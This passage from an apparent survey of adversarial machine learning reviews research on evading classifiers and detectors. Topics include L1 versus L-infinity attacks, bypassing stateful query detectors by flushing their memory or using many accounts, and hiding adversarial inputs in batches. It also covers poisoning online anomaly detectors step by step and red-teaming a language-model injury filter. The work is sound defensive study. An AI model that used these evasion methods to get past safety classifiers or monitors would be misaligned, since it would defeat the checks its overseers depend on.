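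*Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test outside image recognition. Its system checks which quantum processor ran a customer's job, using 1,468 measurements compressed to 119 dimensions. The system's confidence score, based on Mahalanobis distances, caught nearly all targeted L2 attacks. Detection of L-infinity attacks depended on the size of the change and on the device. Attacks that altered only a few measurements were ineffective. These patterns came from very little data. One processor supplied only 25 samples, and a later genuine reading from it was at a distance of more than 40 from its usual centre, compared with an average of 5.8 in training.

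Joint tests can also detect concentrated attacks. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector developed mainly for attacks that change many pixels. The detector also caught nearly all attacks that changed 10 to 100 pixels, and did almost as well against the smallest L1 attacks.

### Concentrated attacks can usually spread out

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether an attacker can replace large changes with small ones. They gave L1 attacks a fixed budget and capped the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 4, enough to turn four values from black to white or to change about 64 values by 16 gray levels each.

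In all 18 pairings of three attacks with six combinations of images and ordinary networks, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate when the change to any one value was capped at 32 gray levels or less. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the typical attack kept 97% of its success, its largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled. In one comparison on larger photographs, the largest change fell from about 117 gray levels to 4 while the total change stayed the same.

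Spreading changes across many pixels makes sense if many pixels have similar influence on the score. With a linear penalty, the attacker then loses little by moving from the most influential pixels to the next most influential ones.

A defender who tested a per-pixel cap only by clipping finished attacks would badly overestimate how well it works against attackers who plan for it. On CIFAR-10, when the researchers clipped every change in finished attacks to at most 16 gray levels, one attack succeeded 47% of the time and another 4%. When the same attacks took the cap into account from the start, both succeeded about 92% of the time.

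Some capped attacks succeeded more often than uncapped ones. Every capped attack is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped searches must have missed some successful attacks. Running one search five times halved the difference. The 97% figure may therefore somewhat understate the value of concentrated changes.

Results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. Against networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the APGD attack fell below the 95% standard under every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs. One plausible reason is that this training reduces the network's total sensitivity but leaves a few pixels with a lot of influence. Caps had little effect on another attack against the same networks, but on the larger photographs that attack succeeded only 6% of the time even without a cap.

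### Defences that assume the wrong norm

The earlier example of strong and weak features shows why a classifier that resists spread-out changes may not resist concentrated ones. In that example, the one strong feature separates the classes as well as the 400 weak ones combined. The table shows the error rates of three linear classifiers.

| Features used | No attack | L-infinity budget of 0.1 | L1 budget of 2 |
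|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 2.9% | 50% |
| Weak features only | 2.3% | 50% | 2.9% |
| Both, with equal influence | 0.2% | 9% | 8% |

The L-infinity attacker cancels all the weak features at once, and the L1 attacker uses its whole budget on the strong one. Using both kinds of feature is a compromise, but if both budgets double, the classifier does no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove a limit for all classifiers in a very similar model. If the L-infinity attacker can reverse the weak features and the L1 attacker can reverse the strong one, any classifier's error rates against the two attackers average at least 50%.

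Real classifiers show a milder version of the same conflict. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table shows robust accuracy. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks.

| Trained against | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
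|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

A developer who tested the first network only against L-infinity attacks would measure 48.1% accuracy and might think it fairly robust. An attacker limited by the total change would reduce its accuracy to 6.3%. *Auto-ART* reports a similar problem in ten published models, whose worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their robustness to L-infinity attacks alone.

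The last row of the table shows that training against the two extreme norms also gives good protection against L2. For a linear score, this follows from the dual norms. If the classifier withstands an L1 budget of $\varepsilon_1$ and an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon_\infty$, then its largest weight is at most $g/\varepsilon_1$ and the sum of its weights is at most $g/\varepsilon_\infty$. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the product of these two limits, so the attacker's L2 cost is at least

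$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61,$$

which is more than the L2 budget of 0.5 in the table. Croce and Hein found that networks roughly follow this rule.

They also found that developers don't have to retrain a network from scratch to cover a second norm. Three more passes through the training data raised one large network's accuracy against all three attacks from 8.1% to 51.2%, though its accuracy against L-infinity attacks alone fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

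Which norm's attacks do the most damage also depends on the budgets. *S2O* (2026) reports 59.9% accuracy against all three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L1 budget of 12. L1 attacks do the most damage at those budgets. When the L-infinity budget rises to 8/255 and the L2 budget to 1.5, accuracy falls to 37.5% and L2 attacks do the most damage.

An attacker might also combine several kinds of change, splitting his budget among them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that against a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains the attacker nothing over choosing the better one for each input, and the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. But combining small pixel changes with a slight rotation or shift of the image can do more damage than either alone.

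Training against several norms helps somewhat with changes that no norm describes well. Croce and Hein tested networks with a larger design against eight other attacks, including patches, artificial fog and distortions of the image's shape. The best network trained against a single norm withstood all eight on 8.6% of images, compared with 15.9% for the one trained against both L-infinity and L1.

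## Can displacement be spread over many inputs or over time?

An attacker who gains nothing by spreading a change over the features of one input may still be able to spread it over many inputs. He can keep sending mildly altered inputs until one succeeds, slightly alter a whole population of inputs, or gradually shift what the classifier treats as normal.

### Many attempts in place of one

Suppose a spammer pays $1 to send a mildly altered message, and each message independently has a 2% chance of passing the filter. He needs 50 messages on average to get one through, for an expected cost of $50. If a heavily disguised message is certain to pass but costs $100, sending mildly altered ones until one passes is cheaper on average.

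Now suppose each failure costs him another 10, perhaps because the email provider closes his account. On average he fails 49 times before he succeeds, so his expected cost rises to 50 + 490 = 540, and the single disguised message becomes cheaper. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failure costs an extra $f$, the expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{c + (1-p)f}{p}.$$

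Halving the chance of success from 2% to 1% raises this cost to 1,090, and doubling the penalty for failure to 20 raises it to 1,030. A defender who can't make the classifier more accurate can therefore deter attackers about as well by punishing failures more heavily.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter blocks one message, it will probably block similar ones too, which makes repetition less useful. But an attacker can use each failure to choose a better next attempt, as in most black-box attacks.

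### Remembering earlier queries

Attempts that build on one another tend to look alike, so a defender who records them can detect the similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence that stores each user's recent queries. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. For each new query, the defence measures the average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries and closes the account if that distance is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if someone submitted them in random order.

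The attacker's cost is then the number of accounts he loses. The table shows averages for attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the gradient, ignores the defence | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Follows the decision boundary, ignores the defence | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimates the gradient, disguises its queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
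| Trains a substitute model on the answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first two rows, the defence closed an account about every 51 queries, which is the fastest it can, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. In the third row, the attacker made his queries look less alike, and each account lasted about 138 queries. The last attack lost the fewest accounts per attempt but usually failed. If the attacker moves on to another image after each failure, he needs about 82/0.14, or 590, accounts for each success.

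An attacker could also try to get his earlier queries removed from the defence's memory. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, he can send 10,000 unrelated images whenever he is about to trigger the defence. At $1.50 per thousand queries, Chen and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500 for the attack in the third row. If the defence instead deletes queries after 100 hours, the waits would add up to more than a year. Both estimates favour the attacker because they assume he knows exactly when he is about to be caught.

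A query history doesn't help against an attacker who prepares his image on his own model and submits only the finished version. It also doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any error. The classifier in this experiment mislabelled 8% of ordinary images, so he would find an error after submitting about 13 unrelated images on average.

Later work found further limits. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the original defence had been tried only on small images, and that it clears its history after each detection. That defence therefore catches only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts. *Blacklight* instead compares each query with a shared database of past queries, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that some attacks bypass this too. Harmless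 queries can also resemble one another, as stills from a security camera do, and so cause false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect at a given rate of false alarms.

### When a flagged query costs more

Many security systems already punish some queries more than others. A social network that receives a holiday photograph simply posts it, but if its classifier flags an image as pornographic, it may suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's cost as

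$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of each one, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each query that the classifier flags. Earlier research had tried to reduce only the total number. In the attacks they examined, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

They then designed attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. Against a commercial detector of adult images, an existing attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published rules suggest, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The new version is better for the attacker if being flagged is at least about as bad as having to send one more query.

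Attacks that tried to keep the L2 change small needed far more extra unflagged queries for each flagged query they avoided. The attack with the fewest flagged queries reduced them from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged queries from about 800 to 1.1 million. This saves money only if a flagged query costs more than roughly 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the ratio on large social networks is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the attack might or might not save money there.

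*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes attacks that balance flagged and unflagged queries instead of only avoiding flagged ones, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That seems right if the defender can tell that the queries come from the same person. A platform that sees 12 apparently unrelated accounts with seven violations each may not notice anything unusual.

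A penalty for failure also works only if the attacker has to fail where the defender can see him. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gives the example of a building where a guard photographs each visitor for a face-recognition system. An intruder who keeps coming back in different patterned glasses to find a pair that fools the system risks arrest every time. But if the system is on sale, he can buy a copy, test glasses at home, and then visit the building once.

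### One error, used many times

In the spam example, 540 was the expected cost of a single success. If the same message keeps working, the spammer pays for the search only once. If he sends 10,000 copies, the search adds 0.054 to the cost of each. It deters him only if it costs more than he expects to earn from all the copies together.

Goodfellow applies this to the test set attack described earlier. If the classifier has a 2% error rate on unaltered inputs, the attacker needs to try about 50 of them to find a mistake. Repeating that misclassified input for the rest of a run of 10,000 gives a total error rate of about 99.5%. To keep the total error rate to 5%, the classifier would need to misclassify only about one in 10,000 unaltered inputs. Adversarial training doesn't help here, because it generally doesn't reduce errors on unaltered inputs and often increases them.

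Randomising the classifier's answers helps only a little. If the classifier mislabels a particular input 60% of the time, an attacker who keeps sending that input succeeds 60% of the time. Blocking exact copies would stop the crudest version of the attack, but an attacker can also reuse a single change, called a universal perturbation, that causes errors when added to many different inputs. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to areas such as lending and network traffic, where an altered input must still obey rules that connect its features, such as a rule about the ratio of a borrower's debt to his income. The paper's method had a success rate between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest method it was compared with.

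Goodfellow recommends classifiers that keep changing after deployment, so that an input that fools one today may not fool it tomorrow. He acknowledges that developers can't yet verify in advance that a classifier will stay reliable as it keeps learning.

### A budget for a whole population

Robustness tests usually limit how far an attacker can move each input, whereas distributionally robust training limits movement across the data as a whole. As Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shapes are not enough*, the developer trains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst distribution of inputs within some distance of the training data. If that distance is measured by averaging how far the inputs move, as in a 2018 training method by Sinha and colleagues, the attacker can make many small moves or a few large ones. For example, if 1,000 inputs can move by an average of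 0.1, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move 100 inputs by 1 and leave the rest alone.

Pushing errors further away still helps against this attacker, but it doesn't stop him completely. If every error is at least $r$ away and the average budget is $b$, he can cause errors on at most a fraction $b/r$ of the inputs. With $b = 0.1$, that is 10% when $r = 1$ and 5% when $r = 2$. If the 0.1 limit applied to each input separately, he could cause no errors in either case.

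When the distances vary, the attacker starts with the inputs closest to an error. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 inputs are 0.2 from an error and the other 800 are 1 away. He spends 40 units on the first 200 and the remaining 60 units on 60 of the others, causing 260 errors in all. A defender who looked only at the typical distance would have predicted 100 errors.

Bechtle and colleagues' own attack, CONSERVAttack, sets no limit on how far any individual input moves. It is designed to preserve the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features, which a person checking the whole dataset would look at. There is no real attacker in this setting. Bechtle and colleagues use the attack to find out how wrong a particle physics classifier could be without the usual checks on simulated data revealing it.

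Limits on the population can still leave individual inputs free to move. For example, if one input's value for a feature rises from 1 to 2 and another's falls from 2 to 1, the distribution of that feature doesn't change. Yet both inputs have moved by 1, and either move may have changed a label.

On a task of separating Higgs boson events from background, the attack changed an average of 89% of the classifier's labels. The distributions of individual features changed little. The correlation matrix changed by up to about a fifth of its overall size, which might be noticeable, and Bechtle and colleagues judged partly by eye how well the altered data matched the original. Their results still show that checking features one at a time or in pairs can miss changes to most of a dataset.

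The attack fooled the classifier less often on a much smaller dataset. The researchers attribute this to each event having more influence on the overall statistics, which makes changes to it harder to hide. A larger dataset probably also gives the attack more opportunities to offset one change with another.

A detector that checked all of an event's features together did much better than the standard checks. After it removed the events it flagged as altered, 5% to 8% of the altered events still fooled the classifier. However, the attack was not designed to evade the detector, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

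### Testing inputs in batches

More data can also help the defender, because random variation averages out over a large batch while a consistent change does not. *USAD*, the statistical detector mentioned earlier, compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones by how widely their internal features are spread and how those features react to random noise. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected practically every batch of 10 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. When the attack was also designed to avoid detection, USAD still caught 82% of batches of 10 and essentially all batches of 20 or more.

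An attacker can respond by mixing his inputs with ordinary ones. The table shows how often *USAD* flagged mixed batches with a reference set of 100 images.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

At 2%, the detector's detection rate was little higher than its false-alarm rate. Halving the share of adversarial images halves the difference between the batch and the clean data. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so detecting the smaller difference takes about four times as many. The reference set has to grow too, because with only 100 clean images, even an enormous batch counts as no more than 100 images in the calculation. This partly explains the weak results in the lower rows.

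If the reference set does keep pace, the number of adversarial inputs an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the batch size. If he can hide 10 in a batch of 100, he can hide about 20 in a batch of 400 and 100 in a batch of 10,000. He gets more attacks through, but they make up a smaller share of the traffic (10%, 5% and 1%). Whether that is good enough for the defender depends on how much harm each attack does.

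This calculation also assumes that the attack changes a statistic the test measures. If the attack preserves those statistics, as CONSERVAttack tries to do with its own set of statistics, a larger batch won't help. Harmless changes can also cause false alarms. *USAD*'s two component tests flagged 8% and 10% of batches from a newer set of unaltered photographs that closely resembled the originals.

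### Moving the trusted region

If a classifier keeps learning, as Goodfellow recommends, and retrains on the inputs it accepts, an attacker can also move the trusted region towards his attack in small steps. This is poisoning rather than evasion, because he changes the classifier until it accepts the harmful input undisguised.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this attack in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, using a simple detector. It accepts any input within a radius $r$ of the centre of its stored data, then recalculates the centre to include the new input. The attacker can't edit the stored data, but he can send inputs. His best strategy is always to send an input at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his target.

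Suppose the detector starts with $n$ points and never discards any. When the attacker's $k$th input arrives, it becomes one of $n + k$ points, so it moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ inputs, the total movement, measured in radii, is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The bound is very close to the true value when $n$ is large. Rearranging it gives $i \approx n(e^{D} - 1)$, so the number of inputs grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph and give their own proof.

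Suppose the detector has a fixed memory of $n$ points and makes room for each new input by removing the equivalent of one average old point. Every attack input then moves the centre by $r/n$, however many came before, so $D_i = i/n$. The table compares the two detectors for $n = 1{,}000$.

| Distance the centre moves | Inputs needed if the detector keeps everything | Inputs needed with a fixed memory |
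|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | About 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | About 22 million | 10,000 |

All of these inputs stay inside the region that the detector accepts, so a defender who penalizes inputs for leaving it never penalizes the attacker, no matter how far the attacker eventually moves the region. The attacker only has to craft and send the inputs.

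Keeping all the data would hinder the attacker, but the detector would also adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Traffic on a computer network, for example, depends heavily on the time of day. With a fixed memory, a larger $n$ slows the attacker and legitimate updates by the same factor. The effort needed to outlast a query history was likewise proportional to the size of the memory.

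Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that replaces the stored point most similar to the new input. They expected this to preserve more of the original data's variety and make the attack harder. In simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate. The rule slowed the attack considerably when the data had only a few dimensions, but with 100 dimensions the attack was almost as fast as against the simpler detector.

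Limiting the attacker's share of the data works much better. Suppose he supplies a fraction $\nu$ of the inputs and the rest are honest inputs that average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved $D$ radii, each of his inputs pushes it forward by $r/n$, while each honest one pulls it back by $Dr/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, which gives

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

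An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, however long he continues. The limit rises to 0.25 radii if he supplies 20% of the data and to 1 radius if he supplies half. To move the centre by three radii, he has to supply at least 75%.

The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest inputs. As the centre moves away from them, some will fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling the centre back. The defender would see this as a rise in false alarms. In a longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov drop the assumption and derive a limit for an attacker who must keep the false-alarm rate below a set level. They report that experiments with real web traffic and known exploits confirmed their bounds.

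A limit on the attacker's share of inputs is easier to enforce on systems with more traffic. On a busy public website, sending three inputs for every honest one would be expensive and easy to notice. On a server that receives a few dozen requests a day, one person could do it from a laptop, so the defender would need some other check before letting the detector learn from the inputs it accepts.

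## Where attackers pay real costs, how much has pricing helped?

An attacker can send requests from a laptop for almost nothing, but he may also have to rent servers, buy a bank card or spend an afternoon looking for a message that gets through. A few researchers have factored this money and time into a classifier's training or measured how much effort a defence adds. The defences made attacks harder, though the classifiers usually made more errors on ordinary inputs.

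### Feature costs in a spam detector

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* is about decision trees, which are common in security software. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and an ensemble combines the answers of many trees. At each step, ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the two classes, while cost-aware training picks the ones that would separate them best after an attack.

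Suppose legitimate links have values of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on some feature, and spam links have values of 7 and 9. An attacker can lower any value by up to 2 or raise it by up to 1. A threshold of 6.5 separates the classes, but the attacker can push the 6 above it and the 7 below it, leaving four of the six links correctly classified. A threshold of 4.5 misclassifies the 6, but the attacker can't push any other link across it, so five of the six are correctly classified with or without an attack. Ordinary training would choose 6.5, while cost-aware training would choose 4.5.

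An expert sets how far each feature can move, with wide ranges for low-cost changes and narrow ones for high-cost changes. The researchers did this for a detector of spam links on Twitter, using about 420,000 tweets and 25 features, most of which describe the chain of redirects behind a link. Removing hashtags has almost no cost for a spammer. Posting many more tweets has a medium cost, because it makes his account look suspicious. Moving his servers closer together, to resemble a legitimate site, has a high cost, because many of them are hijacked machines whose locations he can't choose.

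The researchers then calculated the lowest cost at which an attacker who knows the whole model could evade it. Their solver finds the true minimum, so a weak attack can't have inflated the results. The table shows the share of unaltered spam that was missed, calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and false alarms.

| Training | Range for the cheapest features | Legitimate links flagged | Spam missed | Minimal evasion cost (ordinary = 1) |
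|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1 |
| Cost-aware, narrow ranges | 8% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware, medium ranges | 12% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 10.6 |
| Cost-aware, wide ranges | 32% | 9.6% | 1.7% | 3.4 |
| Same range for every feature | 10% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 15.6 |

The paper's main result is the rise of 10.6 times in the third row. The narrow ranges achieved almost as much with half the false alarms, so most defenders would probably prefer them. Wide ranges did worse on both counts, which means that preparing for a stronger attacker doesn't always make the classifier harder to evade. An earlier training method that ignores differences in cost raised the minimal evasion cost even more, but it flagged nearly one legitimate link in eight. The advantage of using costs here was fewer false alarms for a given amount of protection. (The ordinary model also had fewer and shallower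 trees than the others, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.)

The tenfold rise started from a very low base. The minimal evasion cost rose from about 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where moving one of the cheapest features across its full range costs 1. The researchers ranked the costs relative to one another but didn't estimate them in money, so we can't compare the new cost with a spammer's gain or tell whether any spammer would give up.

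The extra errors also help a spammer who doesn't alter his links. About one unaltered spam link in 360 gets through under ordinary training, compared with about one in 38 under the cost-aware training in the third row. Altering a link became about ten times as expensive, but he now needs to send only about a tenth as many unaltered links for each success. If sending another link costs him almost nothing, the defence may have made his job easier. The defender could change the detector's cut-off to catch more of this spam, but would then flag even more legitimate links. On a platform with a million legitimate links a day, the cost-aware training has already raised false alarms from about 9,000 to 41,000 a day.

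### Fraud priced in dollars

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* prices an attacker's changes in dollars, so their cost can be compared with his gain. One of its datasets has about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. The researchers assume that a fraudster can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for about $20. His gain is the amount of the payment.

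At these prices, attacks on an undefended classifier were very profitable. Against a neural network designed for tables of data, the attacker could disguise nearly every payment and made an average profit of about $125 per success. At each step, he made the change that moved the classifier's score most per dollar. This search was close to optimal, and in at least half of cases he paid the minimum possible.

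The simplest defence is to ignore every feature the attacker can change. They then can't influence the classifier, so a more elaborate defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate. The table shows accuracy on the paper's three tasks.

| Task | All features | Without changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
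| Predicting whether a borrower will repay | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, ignoring the changeable features barely reduces accuracy, so the researchers didn't test any other defence. For loans, it leaves a classifier that is only slightly better than guessing.

For the other two tasks, they used adversarial training with costs. A realistic search for attacks takes thousands of queries for each example, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. They therefore let the simulated attacker follow the gradient by making fractional changes, such as making a device half Android phone and half iPhone at half the price of a full switch. Because a fractional change never costs more than the real one, the simulation includes every attack that a real fraudster could afford.

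They trained against two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every payment. A utility-bounded attacker wants to make at least a certain profit $\tau$ on each payment, so his budget is

$$\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gain from payment $x$. If he wants a profit of $10, he will spend up to $5 to disguise a $15 payment and up to $1,990 to disguise a $2,000 one. He would never buy a $20 card for the first, but would readily buy one for the second. A defender who assumes a single budget of $10 leaves the large payment exposed. One who assumes $30 gives up accuracy to protect the small payment against an attack that would lose money.

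Both defences worked against the attacker they were designed for. A cost-bounded attacker made substantial profits only if he spent more than the defender had assumed. In the fraud data, a utility-bounded attacker succeeded only if he would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. Training the loan classifier against attackers who wanted at least $1 million per loan cut the attacks' success rate by 40% without making the classifier less accurate.

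The results were less consistent when the defender assumed the wrong kind of attacker. Training against utility-bounded attackers also helped against cost-bounded ones. On the loan data, training against cost-bounded attackers helped little against utility-bounded ones, and in some cases the attacker's average profit rose. That average covers only successful attacks, so it can rise without attackers earning more in total, for example if the defence stops attacks on small loans but not on large ones. On the fraud data, training against cost-bounded attackers with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the features attackers could change would have been better.

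The training teaches the classifier to rely less on the type of bank card, so buying a card is less likely to get a payment through. It doesn't change the price of a card, and a large enough payment would justify almost any of the listed prices. The defence therefore works mainly by removing profitable ways to attack rather than by making the existing ones too expensive.

The researchers estimated the prices and treated the features as independent of one another. They point out that the defender only needs a lower limit on each cost, since a classifier that withstands cheap attacks will also withstand the same attacks at higher prices. But a defender who sets every limit close to zero would nearly ignore those features. The attacker in these experiments could also query the classifier thousands of times without penalty, whereas a bank would probably notice thousands of trial payments.

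### Honest people pay too

False alarms are one way in which a defence can harm honest people. Another is to make them pay to meet a stricter standard, like the families in the school example who had to buy books they didn't need. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this as the social burden,

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

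This is the average cost of getting accepted by classifier $f$ among people who deserve acceptance ($y = 1$). Someone the classifier already accepts contributes zero.

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can't improve on the classifier it would use in the absence of gaming without increasing this burden. They assume that moving to a position with a better chance of a good outcome always costs something, that a bigger improvement costs more, and that getting worse is free. For a lender, the good outcome is repayment. The argument has four steps:

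1. An applicant who needs to change will move to the cheapest position that the lender accepts, which is the one with the lowest chance of repayment. Any classifier therefore works like a threshold on that chance.
2. If nobody changed anything, the most accurate threshold would be 50%.
3. When applicants do respond, a threshold below 50% lets in even more people who will probably default. The lender can therefore become more accurate only by raising the threshold.
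4. Raising the threshold never makes it cheaper for anyone to reach, and it makes it more expensive for some people who would have repaid.

The lender can choose any threshold between 50% and the one that makes its decisions most accurate. Most earlier work considered only these two extremes, and Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often lie between them.

The burden may also fall unequally. A study of 301,536 US credit scores found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The scores ran from 0 to 100, and lenders typically require 58 for the best loan rates. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, a stricter threshold widens the gap between the two groups' average burdens.

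Suppose two people would both repay a loan, but one has a score of 50 and the other 60. At a threshold of 58, the first has to gain 8 points and the second none. At 65, they have to gain 15 and 5, so the difference between them grows from 8 points to 10. A gap can also arise between groups with identical scores if each point costs one group more. If a point costs one group 1.5 times as much, for example because lower wages make it harder to pay off debt, that group's burden is 1.5 times as high at every threshold, and the difference in money grows as the threshold rises.

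The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of gaining a point and didn't observe anyone trying to gain one. Their evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The burden also includes costs for people who would give up rather than pay, and it counts all spending as gaming. If paying off a debt makes someone a more reliable borrower, some of that spending is useful.

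How much this matters for other classifiers depends on whether honest people start in the region the classifier accepts. Most legitimate emails are already in the region a spam filter accepts, so making that region costly to reach has little effect on their senders. But a creditworthy person with an unusual financial history starts outside the region a lender accepts and has to pay the same price per point as a fraudster.

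### The price of searching

These costs are for changing an input, but an attacker also has to find a change that works. The attacker in the Twitter study had the complete model and a solver, and the one in the fraud study had unlimited queries. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment knew the filter from the start.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, instead measured the effort of searching for an attack. The team, mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a classifier to catch descriptions of injuries in fiction. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next, which the classifier is meant to block if it introduces a physical injury to any character. Injuries stand in for the far worse failures that developers may one day need to prevent.

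The attackers were paid contractors who tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would pass. They could submit any text that carried the payload, in the terms used by Gilmer and colleagues. They had no starting input, and so no penalty for moving away from one, and an attack took only their time.

The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,500 examples that contractors had written unaided, 12,500 automatic paraphrases, and 4,900 examples written with the help of an editing tool. They measured how long contractors took to find each new failure, including time spent on unsuccessful attempts. The table shows the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

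| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed, with or without the tool. But a contractor with the tool needed only 26 minutes against the trained classifier, compared with 20 minutes for an unaided contractor against the untrained one, so the tool cancelled most of the benefit of the training.

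Training also seemed to reduce what attackers gained from the examples that got through. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier for how severe and explicit the injury was, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. Examples that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers tended to score lower. The worst one to pass the original classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst to pass the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died in the past. A vague hint is less useful to an attacker who needs explicit content, so a defence can reduce his gain even when it doesn't stop him.

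But this evidence is weak because it rests on one person's ratings of a few examples. The contractors also weren't the strongest attackers. The researchers got more explicit injuries past the classifier when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched in different ways. A study that tests only contractors can therefore overestimate how long an attack takes and how much usefulness the attacker loses.

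The classifier flagged about a quarter of harmless sentences, which would be unacceptable in most spam filters. This mattered little here because the language model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary failures. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a test.

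These times are a poor guide to the effort needed against current safety classifiers, because the model was small by current standards, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, though they thought some failures would remain. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) gives some support for this. It reports that language models trained on attacks became clearly more robust as they got larger, while models trained only on ordinary data improved little.

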